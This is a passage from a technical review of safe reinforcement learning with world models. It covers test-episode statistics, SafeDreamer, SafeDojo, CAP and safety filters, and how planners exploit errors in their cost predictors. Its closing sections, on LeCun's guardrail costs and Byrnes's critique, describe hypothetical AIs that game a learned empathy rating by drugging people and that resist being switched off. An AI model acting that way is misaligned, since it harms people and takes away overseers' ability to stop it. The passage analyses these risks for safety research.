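Huang and colleagues trained SafeDreamer five times on each Safety-Gymnasium task and tested each trained agent for ten episodes, for a total of 50 test episodes per task. Having no unsafe steps in all 50 would be slightly better than the nearly zero cost they report, but it still wouldn't show that unsafe episodes are very rare.

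Let $p$ be the true share of episodes with at least one unsafe step. If the episodes are independent, the probability that all 50 are clean is $(1-p)^{50}$. The highest rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one that makes the probability 5%:

$$(1-p)^{50} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 0.058.$$

An agent that acts unsafely in almost 6% of its episodes could therefore complete all 50 test episodes without an unsafe step. Over 1,000 episodes of use, about 58 would contain at least one unsafe step. If one of the 50 test episodes had contained an unsafe step, the upper bound on the rate of unsafe episodes would have been about 9%.

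The assumption of independence is also optimistic, because the 50 episodes come from only five agents. There are only ten episodes of evidence about each agent, so for anyone who wants to use one of them, the same calculation gives an upper bound of 26%. The sample is smaller still for someone who wants to train a new agent and needs to know how often training goes wrong, because only five agents were trained. Even if all five were perfectly safe, up to 45% of training runs could still produce an unsafe agent.

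Stronger claims need many more clean episodes:

| To rule out an unsafe-episode rate above | Clean episodes needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Running 3,000 episodes in a simulator takes little compute compared with training. Huang and colleagues released more than 80 saved agents along with their code, so other researchers could run this test without training anything. The same arithmetic applies to LAMBDA, which As and colleagues also tested for ten episodes, but it matters less there because LAMBDA's average cost is so far above zero that nobody would mistake it for an agent that never acts unsafely.

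### Reruns of SafeDreamer

Other researchers who trained SafeDreamer got mixed results. Latyshev and colleagues compared it with SPOWL, using numerical readings instead of images. SafeDreamer's average cost was at most 0.3 in five tasks, but 7.3 in PointPush1 and 10.3 in PointGoal1. In those two tasks, the standard deviation was about as large as the average, so the cost was probably close to zero in some runs and well above ten in others.

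The other five had low costs but also little reward. In AntGoal1, SafeDreamer couldn't start collecting data, because it needs episodes longer than 16 steps and an episode with the Ant robot can end sooner.

Huang and colleagues found that SafeDreamer beat the other agents on both reward and cost in tasks that included PointGoal1 with numerical readings. They had changed the format of the readings to make them easier for the world model to learn. If Latyshev and colleagues used the standard format, that might explain the difference, but it would mean that SafeDreamer's low cost depended on a favourable choice of inputs.

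The ActSafe experiments are the closest rerun of the original comparison because they used camera images, and BSRP-Lag generally did worse than LAMBDA in them. LAMBDA's creators ran these experiments and SafeDreamer's creators ran the original ones, so each team found that its own agent was better. Each team presumably knew how to tune its own agent and relied on published settings for the other.

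These findings are consistent with the near-zero costs in the original five tasks, but they suggest that those costs depend on the robot, the inputs and the settings, and that a designer shouldn't expect them in a new task without checking.

### Counting clean episodes

If a single failure would be catastrophic, the most useful measure is the share of episodes with no unsafe steps. Wagner and colleagues report this share for SB-TRPO, their algorithm for hard constraints, and for ten other algorithms. None of the 11 uses a world model.

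SB-TRPO (safety-biased trust region policy optimisation) addresses a weakness of CPO. When the cost limit is zero and no policy within reach of the next update meets it, CPO ignores reward and reduces cost as fast as it can. If the goal lies behind a narrow gap and the robot sometimes hits the sides, the fastest way to reduce cost is to stop approaching the gap, so the robot may never learn to steer through it.

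SB-TRPO also reduces cost at every update, but by less than the maximum. If $\pi_k$ is the current policy and $c_k^*$ is the lowest expected cost that one update could reach, the next policy must satisfy

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le J_c(\pi_k) - \beta\,\big(J_c(\pi_k) - c_k^*\big).$$

Wagner and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.75. If the current cost is 40 and one update could lower it to 36, the next policy must have a cost of 37 or less. SB-TRPO looks for the policy with the most reward within that limit. When $\beta$ is 1, SB-TRPO is the same as CPO. Wagner and colleagues prove that these updates converge to the lowest possible cost in problems with a finite number of states, though the practical algorithm only approximates them.

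They trained all the algorithms for 20 million steps on Safety-Gymnasium tasks at level 2, with a limit of zero for every algorithm that needs one. In the three easier tasks, at least 98% of SB-TRPO's episodes were clean. The results in the other four were much worse. The last column below comes from dividing the average cost by the share of episodes that weren't clean:

| Task | Clean episodes | Average episode cost | Average cost of an unsafe episode |
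|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, Push | 79% | 8 | 38 |
| Car robot, Push | 71% | 14 | 48 |
| Point robot, Goal | 68% | 18 | 56 |
| Car robot, Goal | 66% | 18 | 53 |

All four averages would meet the usual limit of 25. But in the Goal tasks, about a third of the episodes were unsafe, and those had more than 50 unsafe steps on average. LAMBDA's final costs are in the same range, but they are also averages, so they don't show whether its episodes are similarly split between clean and very unsafe ones or whether almost every episode has a few unsafe steps.

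Some of the other algorithms had more clean episodes in these four tasks, but mostly because their agents had stopped attempting the task. CPO had the highest share, 93% in the Push task with the Car robot, but its reward was negative. None of the 11 algorithms came close to 100%. Wagner and colleagues attribute this partly to how rarely the agents receive a cost signal and partly to noise in estimates from limited data. They recommend adding other safeguards when such a policy is deployed.

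They also tested raising the limit from 0 to 15. In a task where a swimming robot must stay below a speed limit, CPO's share of clean episodes fell from 99% to 0.1%. In the Circle task, where the Car robot must drive in circles without crossing a boundary, the share fell from 99% to 54%. Not every algorithm did this in every task, but these results support Wagner and colleagues' objection to positive limits. An agent that could have avoided nearly all violations may use up its allowance instead.

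World models seem to help here. In PointGoal2, SB-TRPO earned a reward of 2.4 with a cost of 18 after 20 million steps, while SPOWL earned 13.7 with a cost of 4.8 after 5 million. Latyshev and colleagues don't give SPOWL's share of clean episodes. The comparison is also slightly unfair to SB-TRPO, because its figures come from the last 50 episodes of training and SPOWL's come from separate test episodes.

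### Testing outside the training simulator

Wagner and colleagues write that they care about the policy's safety at deployment. Like As and colleagues and Huang and colleagues, they measure it in fresh episodes of the training simulator, so the confidence bounds above apply only to such episodes. Even 3,000 PointGoal1 episodes without a violation would not show whether the policy is safe in a room with differently shaped obstacles or on a robot with worn brakes.

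SafeDreamer has been tested on physical tasks at least once. *FOSP* (2024), which proposes training a safe policy on recorded data and then fine-tuning it, uses SafeDreamer's BSRP-Lag variant as a baseline on real-world tasks that the agents had not seen before. The researchers also fine-tuned SafeDreamer, so the comparison measures how well it adapts to a new setting with further training. It doesn't show whether a policy that was safe in the simulator stays safe without retraining.

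*SafeDojo* (2026), released in June by researchers at Peking University and elsewhere, includes tests with changed layouts and with real robots. It applies cost-constrained learning to a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs movements for a robot arm. The arm must complete the task without touching an obstacle. Training goes like this:

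1. The policy proposes 16 attempts at the same task, in chunks of eight movements.
2. The world model, a video generator fine-tuned to respond to the robot's actions, predicts the camera images that would follow each chunk.
3. One network estimates from each predicted image whether the task has succeeded. Another estimates the probability of touching the obstacle at each step, using the current latent state and the proposed movements.
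4. The cost of an attempt is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities.
5. The policy becomes more likely to repeat attempts with above-average reward and less likely to repeat those with above-average cost. A Lagrange multiplier sets the weight on cost.
6. The multiplier rises if the average cost of the 16 attempts is above 0.2, and falls if it is below.

The policy never collides with anything real during this process, but the world model and the contact predictor learned from 1,500 recorded attempts per group of four tasks. Half of those attempts included collisions, all of them in a simulator.

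The researchers trained with obstacles near the object that the arm had to pick up. They then tested the policy on new episodes of this kind, on changed layouts with the obstacle further away but in the arm's path, and on real arms. They compared it with six other systems, three of which are in the table below. OpenVLA-OFT is the model that SafeDojo starts from, fine-tuned only on collision-free demonstrations. SafeVLA trains the same model under a cost limit but without a world model, and AEGIS adds a filter that corrects unsafe movements. "Safe success" means completing the task without touching the obstacle, and the collision rates are averages over the 16 simulated tasks:

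| System | Safe success, training-type layouts | Collisions, training-type layouts | Safe success, changed layouts | Collisions, changed layouts | Safe success, real robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 39.0% | 36.1% | 43.4% | 29.4% | 10% |
| SafeVLA | 45.0% | 28.8% | 49.5% | 24.1% | 36% |
| AEGIS | 28.5% | 18.5% | 30.5% | 11.5% | 16% |
| SafeDojo | 53.3% | 27.3% | 49.6% | 26.3% | 70% |

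Most of what SafeDojo learned about avoiding obstacles seems not to have carried over to the new layouts. It collided 9 percentage points less often than OpenVLA-OFT on the training-type layouts, but only 3 points less often on the new ones. The collision rates of the other three systems in the table fell by between 5 and 7 points, so the new layouts were evidently easier to handle without collisions, yet SafeDojo's rate barely changed. SafeVLA, which has no world model, collided slightly less often than SafeDojo on the new layouts.

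The results on real robots are more encouraging, though they come from only ten trials in each of five tasks. SafeDojo completed 76% of the 50 trials but touched the obstacle in three of the trials it completed, so its safe success rate was 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 81%. WoVR, another of the six systems used for comparison, also trains in a world model but has no safety constraint. It completed 66% of its trials but only 22% safely. Because both systems learned from simulated futures, the gap is decent evidence that predicting contact helped on real hardware. The trials don't show whether the policy would work on a real robot without preparation, because the researchers first adapted the system with 50 collision-free demonstrations of each task.

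For one simulated task, in which the arm had to pick up a bowl and place it on a plate, the researchers also report the cost that the world model predicted. The trained policy's predicted cost averaged 0.101, about half the limit of 0.2, but when they ran the policy in the simulator, the arm hit the obstacle in 28% of episodes. The two numbers measure different things, since the first is an average of the highest contact probabilities and the second is the share of episodes with a collision. Still, the policy met its safety constraint by a wide margin in the world model without reliably avoiding the obstacle in the simulator.

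## Why plans predicted to be safe incur costs

A plan that looks safe in a world model, as SafeDojo's did, can turn out unsafe for two quite different reasons.

### Omitted and underestimated costs

Wang and colleagues distinguish hazards that the cost function leaves out from hazards that it includes but the model underestimates. Suppose a robot breaks a vase. If the designer never gave vases a cost, even a perfect prediction of the collision would not have changed the plan. If vases do have a cost but the model predicted that the robot would miss this one, the error was in the prediction rather than the cost function.

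The actual cost shows which of these happened. If the designer omitted vases, the robot incurs no cost for breaking one. If the model underestimated the danger, the robot incurs a cost of 1 where the model predicted a cost near 0.

Benchmark results therefore can't reveal omitted hazards, because a benchmark counts only the costs its designers specified. The remedies below can't fix omissions because they all correct predictions, and an omission requires a better cost function. Underestimates can come from accumulated prediction errors, a biased cost critic or the planner's own search.

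### Errors that build up over simulated steps

To evaluate a plan, the world model predicts the state after the first action, then uses that prediction as the starting point for the next one. SafeDreamer does this 15 times, and every prediction inherits the errors of the ones before it. If each step adds a new error of at most $\varepsilon$ and multiplies the existing error by at most $L$, the error after $H$ steps is at most

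$$\varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{H-1}).$$

If each of 15 steps adds a new error of 1 cm, the bound is 5 cm for $L = 0.8$, 15 cm for $L = 1$ and 72 cm for $L = 1.2$. These are worst cases, since errors in different directions partly cancel. But Safety Gym's cost jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a hazard, so an error of a few centimetres can make an unsafe plan look safe.

The cost predictor can add its own errors. It learned from latent states computed from real images, but after several simulated steps it may receive a latent state unlike any of those. Wang and colleagues also point out that model error can be concentrated in particular places, so a model with low average error may still be wrong about a rarely visited spot beside a hazard.

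Replanning limits the build-up because each new plan starts from a fresh observation. A shorter planning horizon also limits it, but the planner then can't account for distant hazards. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, planning 20 or 30 steps ahead was safer than planning 10 steps ahead. But each horizon had its own world model, so the longer horizon may not fully explain the difference in safety.

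Accumulated error can also make a safe plan look dangerous, so it doesn't explain why actual costs would tend to exceed predicted ones, but the next two mechanisms do.

### Cost critics that estimate too low

Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, trace many violations during training to the cost critic. When an agent is over its limit, training favours the actions with the lowest estimated future cost. The lowest of several noisy estimates is usually too low, even if each estimate is right on average:

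$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_a \big(Q_c(s,a) + \epsilon_a\big)\big] \;\le\; \min_a Q_c(s,a).$$

Here $Q_c(s,a)$ is the true future cost of action $a$ in state $s$, and $\epsilon_a$ is an error that averages zero. Suppose two actions both have a true future cost of 10, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 8 or 12. The lower estimate is 8 three times out of four, so it averages 9. With ten such actions, the lowest estimate is almost always 8. The critic then trains its estimate for the previous state on this low number, so the bias spreads to earlier states.

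Gao and colleagues measured the bias by comparing critics' cost estimates with the average cost of 1,000 episodes run under the same policy. For both CPO and an agent with a PID-controlled multiplier, the estimates were consistently too low during training.

Neither agent has a world model, but the mechanism should also affect LAMBDA and the version of SafeDreamer with a trained policy, since both train a policy to reduce a critic's estimates. LAMBDA's pessimism has the opposite effect. The version of SafeDreamer that plans with a cost critic is probably less affected, because that critic learns from a policy that ignores cost.

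Their remedy is memory-driven intrinsic cost estimation (MICE), which gives the agent a memory of places where it got into trouble:

1. Store the unsafe states that the latest policy visited, in compressed form.
2. Compare each new state with the ten most similar states in the memory, and give it an extra cost that is higher the closer they are.
3. Add the extra cost to the target that the critic learns from.
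4. Compare the critic's estimates with the costs of real trajectories, and reduce the weight on the extra cost if the estimates are too high or raise it if they are too low.

Gao and colleagues trained MICE for 10 million steps on four navigation tasks and four tasks with a speed limit. It had far fewer violations than the comparison agents, and its reward was generally similar or better. Replacing the extra cost with a fixed constant lowered the reward, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. So the benefit comes from raising the estimates near known dangers rather than everywhere.

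MICE reduces reward only slightly, but searching its memory takes extra computation, and using more neighbours makes the agent both safer and slower. MICE also needs examples of unsafe states. The agent has to enter those states to collect them, unless someone fills the memory from recorded data, which the researchers suggest for cases such as driving.

### How planning selects missed hazards

A planner can choose an unsafe plan even if its cost predictor has no bias of this kind. It discards plans whose predicted cost is too high, then picks the remaining plan with the highest predicted reward. Unsafe plans are often shortcuts that earn more reward, so if the predictor fails to flag one, the planner tends to pick it.

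Suppose one fifth of sampled plans are unsafe and the predictor misses 2% of those, independently of each other. Suppose also that every unsafe plan earns more than every safe one. Each sampled plan then has a $0.2 \times 0.02 = 0.004$ chance of being an unsafe plan that passes. The chance that at least one of $N$ samples is such a plan is

$$1 - (1 - 0.004)^N.$$

The chance of sampling at least one such plan is about 18% with 50 samples, 87% with 500 and nearly 100% with 5,000. The planner picks such a plan whenever one is available.

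With 500 samples, the planner in this example ends up with an unsafe plan 87% of the time, even though the predictor catches 98% of unsafe plans and only one in 200 of the plans that pass is unsafe. The predictor would do well in a test on randomly chosen plans, but the planner doesn't choose at random. Wang and colleagues make the general point that a model can be well calibrated on average without being well calibrated on the plans a planner selects.

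*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) argues that good predictive performance isn't enough for safe planning, for the same reason. It proposes a stricter standard, under which a model is safe only if it never reverses the true ranking of any two policies. The predictor above would fail this standard because of 0.4% of the plans.

Even if only half of the missed plans earn more than the best safe plan, the chance of choosing an unsafe plan with 500 samples is still 63%.

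### Better predictors, shared errors and averaging

Improving the predictor helps, but more search can undo the improvement:

| Unsafe plans missed | 50 samples | 500 samples | 5,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 87% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |

A tenfold reduction in misses almost exactly offsets a tenfold increase in samples. With 500 samples, the risk stays at 1% only if the predictor misses no more than one unsafe plan in 10,000.

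The example also assumes independent errors, but in practice similar plans are likely to share them. Suppose 500 plans fall into 50 groups of ten near-identical plans, and the predictor is either right or wrong about a whole group. The chance of an unsafe choice is then 18%, the same as with 50 independent plans.

At the extreme, the predictor might miss every unsafe plan in 2% of situations and none in the others. The risk would then be about 2% however many plans the planner tried. That is a much lower risk per decision, but the agent would make the same mistake every time it met one of those situations.

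Isolated errors affect SafeDreamer's planner less because it draws its final plan from a Gaussian fitted to the top-ranked plans. With 500 samples, the example produces two missed plans on average. If a planner averaged its 50 best plans, those two would make up 4% of the average and have little effect.

Averaging can't reduce an error that the plans share, though. If the predictor misses the costs along a whole route, all 50 of the best plans may take that route, and the next round will then sample it even more.

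### Measurements of the selection effect

In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in planners that use two kinds of world model, DINO-WM and JEPA-WM. They define "cost" as the distance between the final state and a goal, so their results measure task failures, not safety violations. But these planners also pick the plan with the best predicted outcome, so they are open to the same problem.

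The DINO-WM planner was tested on 112 short tasks from the Metaworld benchmark, such as opening a door with a simulated robot arm. The plan with the lowest predicted cost failed in 68 of them. In all 68, the actual cost was higher than predicted, with a median ratio of actual to predicted cost of 2.3. Each task also had a known solution with an actual cost of zero, but the model predicted a cost of 0.58 for the known solutions and 0.32 for the plans the planner chose.

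These failures came from the model's predictions rather than a badly chosen cost function. When Jia and colleagues applied the cost function to what really happened, a successful plan scored better than a failed one about 94% of the time. When they applied it to the model's predictions, the figure was 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

Searching four times as many plans lowered the predicted cost in 108 of the 112 tasks, but successes fell from 45 to 43. With JEPA-WM, successes rose from 27 to 34, which could be chance. DINO-WM's predictions were better in PushT, a simpler task of pushing a T-shaped block, and there the larger search raised successes from 62 to 70 out of 96. More search seems to help mainly when the model is accurate.

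In their theoretical analysis, the errors vary continuously and plans are not simply caught or missed. If the errors are independent and Gaussian with spread $\sigma$, and the plans differ little in reality, the chosen plan looks better than it is by roughly

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}.$$

This is $3.5\sigma$ with 500 plans and $4.1\sigma$ with 5,000. The underestimate grows much more slowly with search than the risk in the worked example, so the danger of extra search depends on whether the predictor makes a few large errors or many small ones.

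A prediction error that is the same for every plan has no effect in these experiments, because it doesn't change which plan has the lowest predicted cost. It would matter to a planner with a fixed cost limit, since underestimating every plan's cost by the same amount lets more unsafe plans pass. The relative threshold that Latyshev and colleagues use in SPOWL largely avoids this problem.

Averaging worked best on Metaworld. For each of 168 new tasks, Jia and colleagues took the 30 most relevant action sequences from recorded demonstrations. Carrying out the average of these sequences, without using a model, solved 127 tasks. Using a model to choose among the same 30 solved 84 or 87, depending on the model. But in a task where the agent has to pass through a door, averaging solved only 3 of 64 cases, because the demonstrations went through the door at different times.

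### Violations that the model did predict

Selection doesn't account for every violation. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* tested planners in PointGoal1 and PointGoal2, with a learned function that predicts the robot's distance from the nearest hazard. A plan passes if it keeps the robot outside a safety margin and doesn't let the robot approach that margin too quickly. Each episode ends at the first violation.

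With a margin of at least 0.1 metres, 93% to 98% of violations followed a plan that had failed this test. The planner had found no plan that passed but still had to act. SafeDreamer's fallback is for this situation. A better cost predictor wouldn't have helped much, since the robot would have needed to avoid getting into that position or to have a safe way out.

The pattern was the same for planners that drew 65,536 plans in each of six rounds, even though the worked example suggests that drawing so many would go very badly. The margin probably explains much of this, because a prediction error does no harm unless it is bigger than the margin. The robot's readings also include the directions and distances of hazards, which makes prediction easier than it is from camera images.

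Without a margin, 57% of episodes in PointGoal1 ended in a violation, even though the planner had a plan predicted to be safe at 97% of its steps. A margin of 0.5 metres cut this share to 7%, but it also cut the average return to 0.6, from a peak of 1.9 at a margin of 0.1 metres.

In PointGoal2, which has more obstacles, violations fell from 37% to 13% with a margin of 0.1 or 0.2 metres, but rose to 43% at 0.5 metres, where the average return was negative. When there are many obstacles, a wide margin can leave the planner with no acceptable plan.

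### Raising the predicted cost where the model is uncertain

A fixed margin is the same everywhere, whereas the model is more reliable in some places than in others. CAP, the method in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, adds a penalty to the predicted cost that depends on how uncertain the model is. A plan must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(c_t + \kappa\, u_t\big)\Big] \le d,$$

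where $u_t$ is the uncertainty at step $t$, $\kappa$ sets how much it counts and $\gamma$ gives later steps less weight. For camera images, $u_t$ is the amount by which several networks disagree about the next latent state. If $\kappa$ is zero, CAP reduces to the robust planner that Liu and colleagues proposed.

The researchers prove that a large enough penalty keeps the actual cost within the limit with high probability, if the numbers of states and actions are finite. The required penalty is very large. In a world with 64 states and four actions, with 95% confidence, $u$ is still about 0.89 after the agent has tried an action 100 times in the same state. This is close to the cost of an unsafe step, and the proof multiplies it by a further factor, so the agent would treat even familiar actions as dangerous. The researchers acknowledge that there may be no policy that can meet such a constraint.

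In practice, CAP adjusts $\kappa$ after each episode according to the actual cost $J_c$:

$$\kappa \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \kappa + \alpha\,(J_c - d)\big).$$

The size of each adjustment depends on $\alpha$. The adjustment resembles a Lagrange multiplier update, but a multiplier makes the agent weigh predicted cost more heavily, while $\kappa$ makes it rely less on low cost predictions.

In 100 randomly generated grid worlds, CAP had no violations during training and came close to the best possible reward. Versions with a fixed $\kappa$ had violations and earned less. The researchers then tested CAP on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with a speed limit, and on Car-Racing, in which a car seen from above must not skid. The table compares it with two algorithms that have no world model. The shares come from dividing the number of episodes over the limit by the number of training episodes:

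| Task and limit | Agent | Training steps | Reward | Final cost | Training episodes over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 152 | CAP | 100,000 | 1,456 | 144 | 1.7 (2%) |
| HalfCheetah, 152 | PPO-Lagrangian | 1 million | 1,437 | 151 | 108 (11%) |
| Car-Racing, 0 | CAP | 200,000 | 21.7 | 0.4 | 93 (47%) |
| Car-Racing, 0 | FOCOPS | 1 million | 23.4 | 0.8 | 581 (58%) |

CAP clearly reduced the violation rate in HalfCheetah. In Car-Racing, most of the reduction in violations came from shorter training, as it did for LAMBDA, and nearly half of CAP's episodes still broke the limit.

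With a fixed $\kappa$, values of 0 and 0.1 often left the cost above the limit, while a value of 10 made the agent too cautious to learn the task. Adapting $\kappa$ avoids having to guess its value, but $\kappa$ increases only after a real episode has exceeded the limit. If the limit is zero, $\kappa$ can never decrease, and the same is true of a Lagrange multiplier. If all the networks make the same mistake, $u_t$ is close to zero, so multiplying it by $\kappa$ has almost no effect.

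### Checking the prediction in a second way

Pham and Bera (2026), in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, found a planner exploiting LeWorldModel, a JEPA-type model. In one PushT run, the planner reduced the predicted distance to the goal to 4.40, below the 4.75 the model predicted for an expert's actions. Meanwhile, the planner's actions moved further and further from the expert's, and its largest action was 2.3 times as big as the expert's largest.

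Their planner, LEAP, leaves the world model unchanged and adds a second test. A small network, trained on 9,000 labelled examples, decodes the predicted latent state into a numerical description of the situation. The planner then minimises

$$\big\|\hat z_H - z_g\big\|^2 + 10\,E_{\text{state}},$$

where $\hat z_H$ is the final predicted latent state, $z_g$ is the latent state of the goal image, and $E_{\text{state}}$ is the average squared difference between the decoded description and the goal's over the last two predicted steps. A plan with a good latent score still ranks badly if the decoded description doesn't match the goal.

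LEAP also starts its search from actions suggested by a network trained on recorded trajectories, refines them by following the gradient, and clips any that are out of range. Across four simulated tasks with 100 trials each, the whole system succeeded 94.8% of the time, compared with 77.5% for LeWorldModel's usual planner. Planning took 1.28 seconds per trial instead of 1.20.

Most of the improvement seems to come from the new search, not the second test. In a smaller comparison with 50 trials per task, the usual planner averaged 77.0%, LEAP without the second test averaged 91.0%, and the full system averaged 96.5%. Starting near recorded actions may have helped by keeping the planner where the model is accurate, though Pham and Bera did not test that separately.

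The second test didn't reduce success at the chosen weight, but its effect depended on the weight. In a task where a simulated arm must reach a target, weights of 1 and 3 lowered success from 86% to 68%, while a weight of 10 raised it to 92%. The method also needs labelled training data and a numerical description of the goal.

These experiments contain no safety cost. A second test of this kind could be applied to hazards, but it would have the same limitation as it does here. The decoder works from the same predicted latent state as the original score, so if the model mispredicts where the robot will end up, both tests can be wrong at once.

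### Correcting safety estimates during operation

CAP relies on disagreement between networks to show where the model is unreliable. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, show how that can fail. They trained a world model of a simulated car, then added a slippery region where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The predictions of the networks in the ensemble still agreed, and a safety filter that relied on their disagreement let the car crash into an obstacle.

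Their own filter measures how wrong the model has just been. At each step it does the following:

1. Compute the latent state from the new image, and measure its distance from the latent state the model had predicted.
2. Use past errors to set a radius meant to cover 80% of them. Widen it after an error that falls outside, and narrow it gradually after errors that fall inside.
3. Search all latent states within that radius of the next prediction for the one with the lowest safety value. This value estimates how close the robot will come to failure even if it acts as safely as it can from then on.
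4. If the lowest value is at or below a threshold, hand control to a backup policy trained for safety.

The filter caps the radius at a maximum set from earlier recordings, and uses that maximum at first, while it has little data. In the slippery region, the prediction error rose sharply, the radius grew, and the backup policy steered the car away in time.

Cao and Bansal then tested the filter on a simulated robot arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. With the model's ordinary errors, the filter had the fewest failures of the methods tested. When the researchers delayed the images or changed the length of a time step, it had the highest success rate. The filter that relied on disagreement had fewer failures in those conditions, but it intervened so often that the arm frequently stalled.

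Another experiment consisted of 480 trials in which a real arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. The arm replayed recorded movements, some of which would have missed the bin, and the filter had to intervene before the tomato was lost. With images ten steps old, the next best method rescued half as many of the failing throws as the filter did.

With this filter, the robot left more tasks unfinished because its normal policy had never learned to resume after an interruption. Leaving a task unfinished is usually better than breaking a vase. The filter also took about 40 milliseconds per step, roughly twice as long as the others, but this was fast enough for a robot making 15 decisions a second.

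The method's guarantee is weak. At the settings for the real arm, it states with 75% confidence that the prediction error will exceed the radius on at most a fraction $0.45 + 17/T$ of the steps in a run of $T$ steps. It also assumes that new runs resemble the earlier recordings, but the filter's interventions can make them differ. Even when the guarantee holds, it doesn't limit how often the robot fails, because it covers only how often the prediction error exceeds the radius.

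After its cautious start, the filter responds only after it observes an error, which may be too late if the first error it observes is the collision itself. It also assumes that the latent state computed from the latest image is correct. If the sensors don't show a hazard, the prediction and the observation can match perfectly and both be wrong.

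## What the results show about guardrail costs in capable planners

LeCun bases his case for guardrail costs on how the planner chooses its actions, not on benchmark results. He argues that if a system can act only by minimising its objectives, and those include the guardrails, it cannot bypass the guardrails. In his Harvard slides, he concludes that guardrails can make such systems "safe by construction".

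### The claim at its strongest

In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton said that AI systems would need something like "maternal instincts" towards people. LeCun replied that this was a simplified version of his own proposal. According to Crest Africa, he wants to hard-wire AI systems so that they can act only to achieve goals people set, and only within guardrails. He named "submission to humans" and "empathy" as essential guardrails, along with simpler ones such as "don't run people over", and compared them to the instincts of animals and humans.

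He contrasts this design with large language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, LeCun reasons, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

$$(1-e)^n.$$

If each token has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, a 1,000-token answer has a 37% chance of containing no errors. LeCun concludes that autoregressive language models are not controllable. A planner, by contrast, predicts the outcome of a whole sequence of actions and can discard the sequence before acting. According to Brown University, LeCun said in his lecture there that acting without being able to predict the consequences "might be dangerous".

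The claim holds up well in a simple version of his architecture. Suppose a guardrail function gives 1 for each predicted state that breaks the guardrail and 0 for every other state, and the task cost is never negative. With a guardrail weight of $u$, any plan that is predicted to break the guardrail even once scores at least $u$. If the planner also has a plan with no predicted violation and a task cost of $D$, it will never choose a violating plan as long as

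$$u > D.$$

For example, a robot that stands still 10 metres from its goal has a task cost of 10. With a weight of 11, standing still has a lower total cost than any plan with a predicted unsafe step, however much distance that plan would save. The designer only has to set the weight high enough. Pham and Bera use the same property in LEAP, their planner for a JEPA world model. Neither of its two cost terms can be negative, so the total is low only when both terms are low.

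This argument holds only under three conditions. The planner must have at least one safe plan, and even standing still may be unsafe if something is about to hit the robot. The configurator must never lower the weight too far. The reward from any other term must also be limited, although LeCun's intrinsic cost includes drives that make the agent feel "good", for instance when it meets a new situation.

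How much risk a planner accepts also depends on whether it considers the average or the worst case. Suppose a shortcut leaves the robot 1 metre from the goal and a detour leaves it 4 metres away, and the shortcut has a probability $p$ of one unsafe step. A planner that minimises the average total takes the shortcut if $1 + up < 4$, where $u$ is the weight on an unsafe step. It therefore accepts a risk of up to about 27% with a weight of 11, and 0.3% with a weight of 1,000. A worst-case planner would reject the shortcut at either weight. It would also reject many ordinary actions, such as driving past a pedestrian, because they always have some conceivable bad outcome.

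A high enough weight on a guardrail cost can make a planner respect the guardrail in its own predictions. That protects people only if the guardrail describes the harm correctly and the predictions are right.

### Who can write "empathy" as a function?

"Don't run people over" is similar to the costs in Safety Gym. A designer could write it as a limit on how close a moving vehicle gets to a person, if the predicted state contains both positions. Submission and empathy are much harder to define.

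LeCun's 2022 position paper suggests hard-wiring a drive that makes the agent feel good "when perceiving joy in nearby humans to motivate empathy". Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who works on agents that plan with a learned model, quotes that passage in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He argues that nobody knows how to write an intrinsic cost that would produce the motives LeCun wants. The paper gives the matter only a few sentence fragments, so Byrnes works out one way of building the drive:

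1. Record video and sound while the robot does various things.
2. Have people rate the recordings for signs such as joy in the humans nearby.
3. Train a network to predict the ratings.
4. Freeze the network and add its output to the intrinsic cost.

This drive would be immutable, as LeCun requires. But the network might give an excellent rating to a scene in which the AI has strapped people into beds and put them on morphine and heroin drips, and they deliriously thank it for keeping the drugs flowing. Byrnes argues that the drive gives no strong reason to expect the agent not to do this, though he doesn't claim that it necessarily would.

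The frozen network has to score scenes unlike any that people rated, and the critic plans unlike any the agent has carried out. Searching for the lowest-cost plan makes both problems worse, because the search tends to pick plans that the network or the critic scores better than it should. In another of Byrnes's examples, an AI that likes watching films of happy people starts making its own and discovers that certain odd textures raise the rating enormously, which gives it a reason to stop anyone who might turn the films off.

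Byrnes also worries about the more basic drives in LeCun's paper, such as hunger, pain and curiosity. An agent that wants to avoid running out of power, or to keep exploring, has a reason to prevent people from switching it off. He thinks removing these drives wouldn't solve the problem, because curiosity may be essential to learning and because ordinary goals, such as designing a better solar cell, create the same incentive.

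LeCun and Byrnes disagree about what makes a machine dangerous. In his slides, LeCun dismisses the idea of a robot takeover as projecting human nature onto machines, and says that even in humans, intelligence doesn't go along with a desire to dominate. That may well be true, but Byrnes's argument doesn't depend on that desire, only on a planner that predicts a higher cost if someone switches it off.

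### Pixels, latent variables and a moving target

One reply to Byrnes is that LeCun's cost module would never rate raw video, because its input is the state that perception produces or the states that the world model predicts. The reply is correct about the paper, and it weakens the film example, because a good representation might distinguish people in the room from people on a screen and might not be affected by an odd texture.

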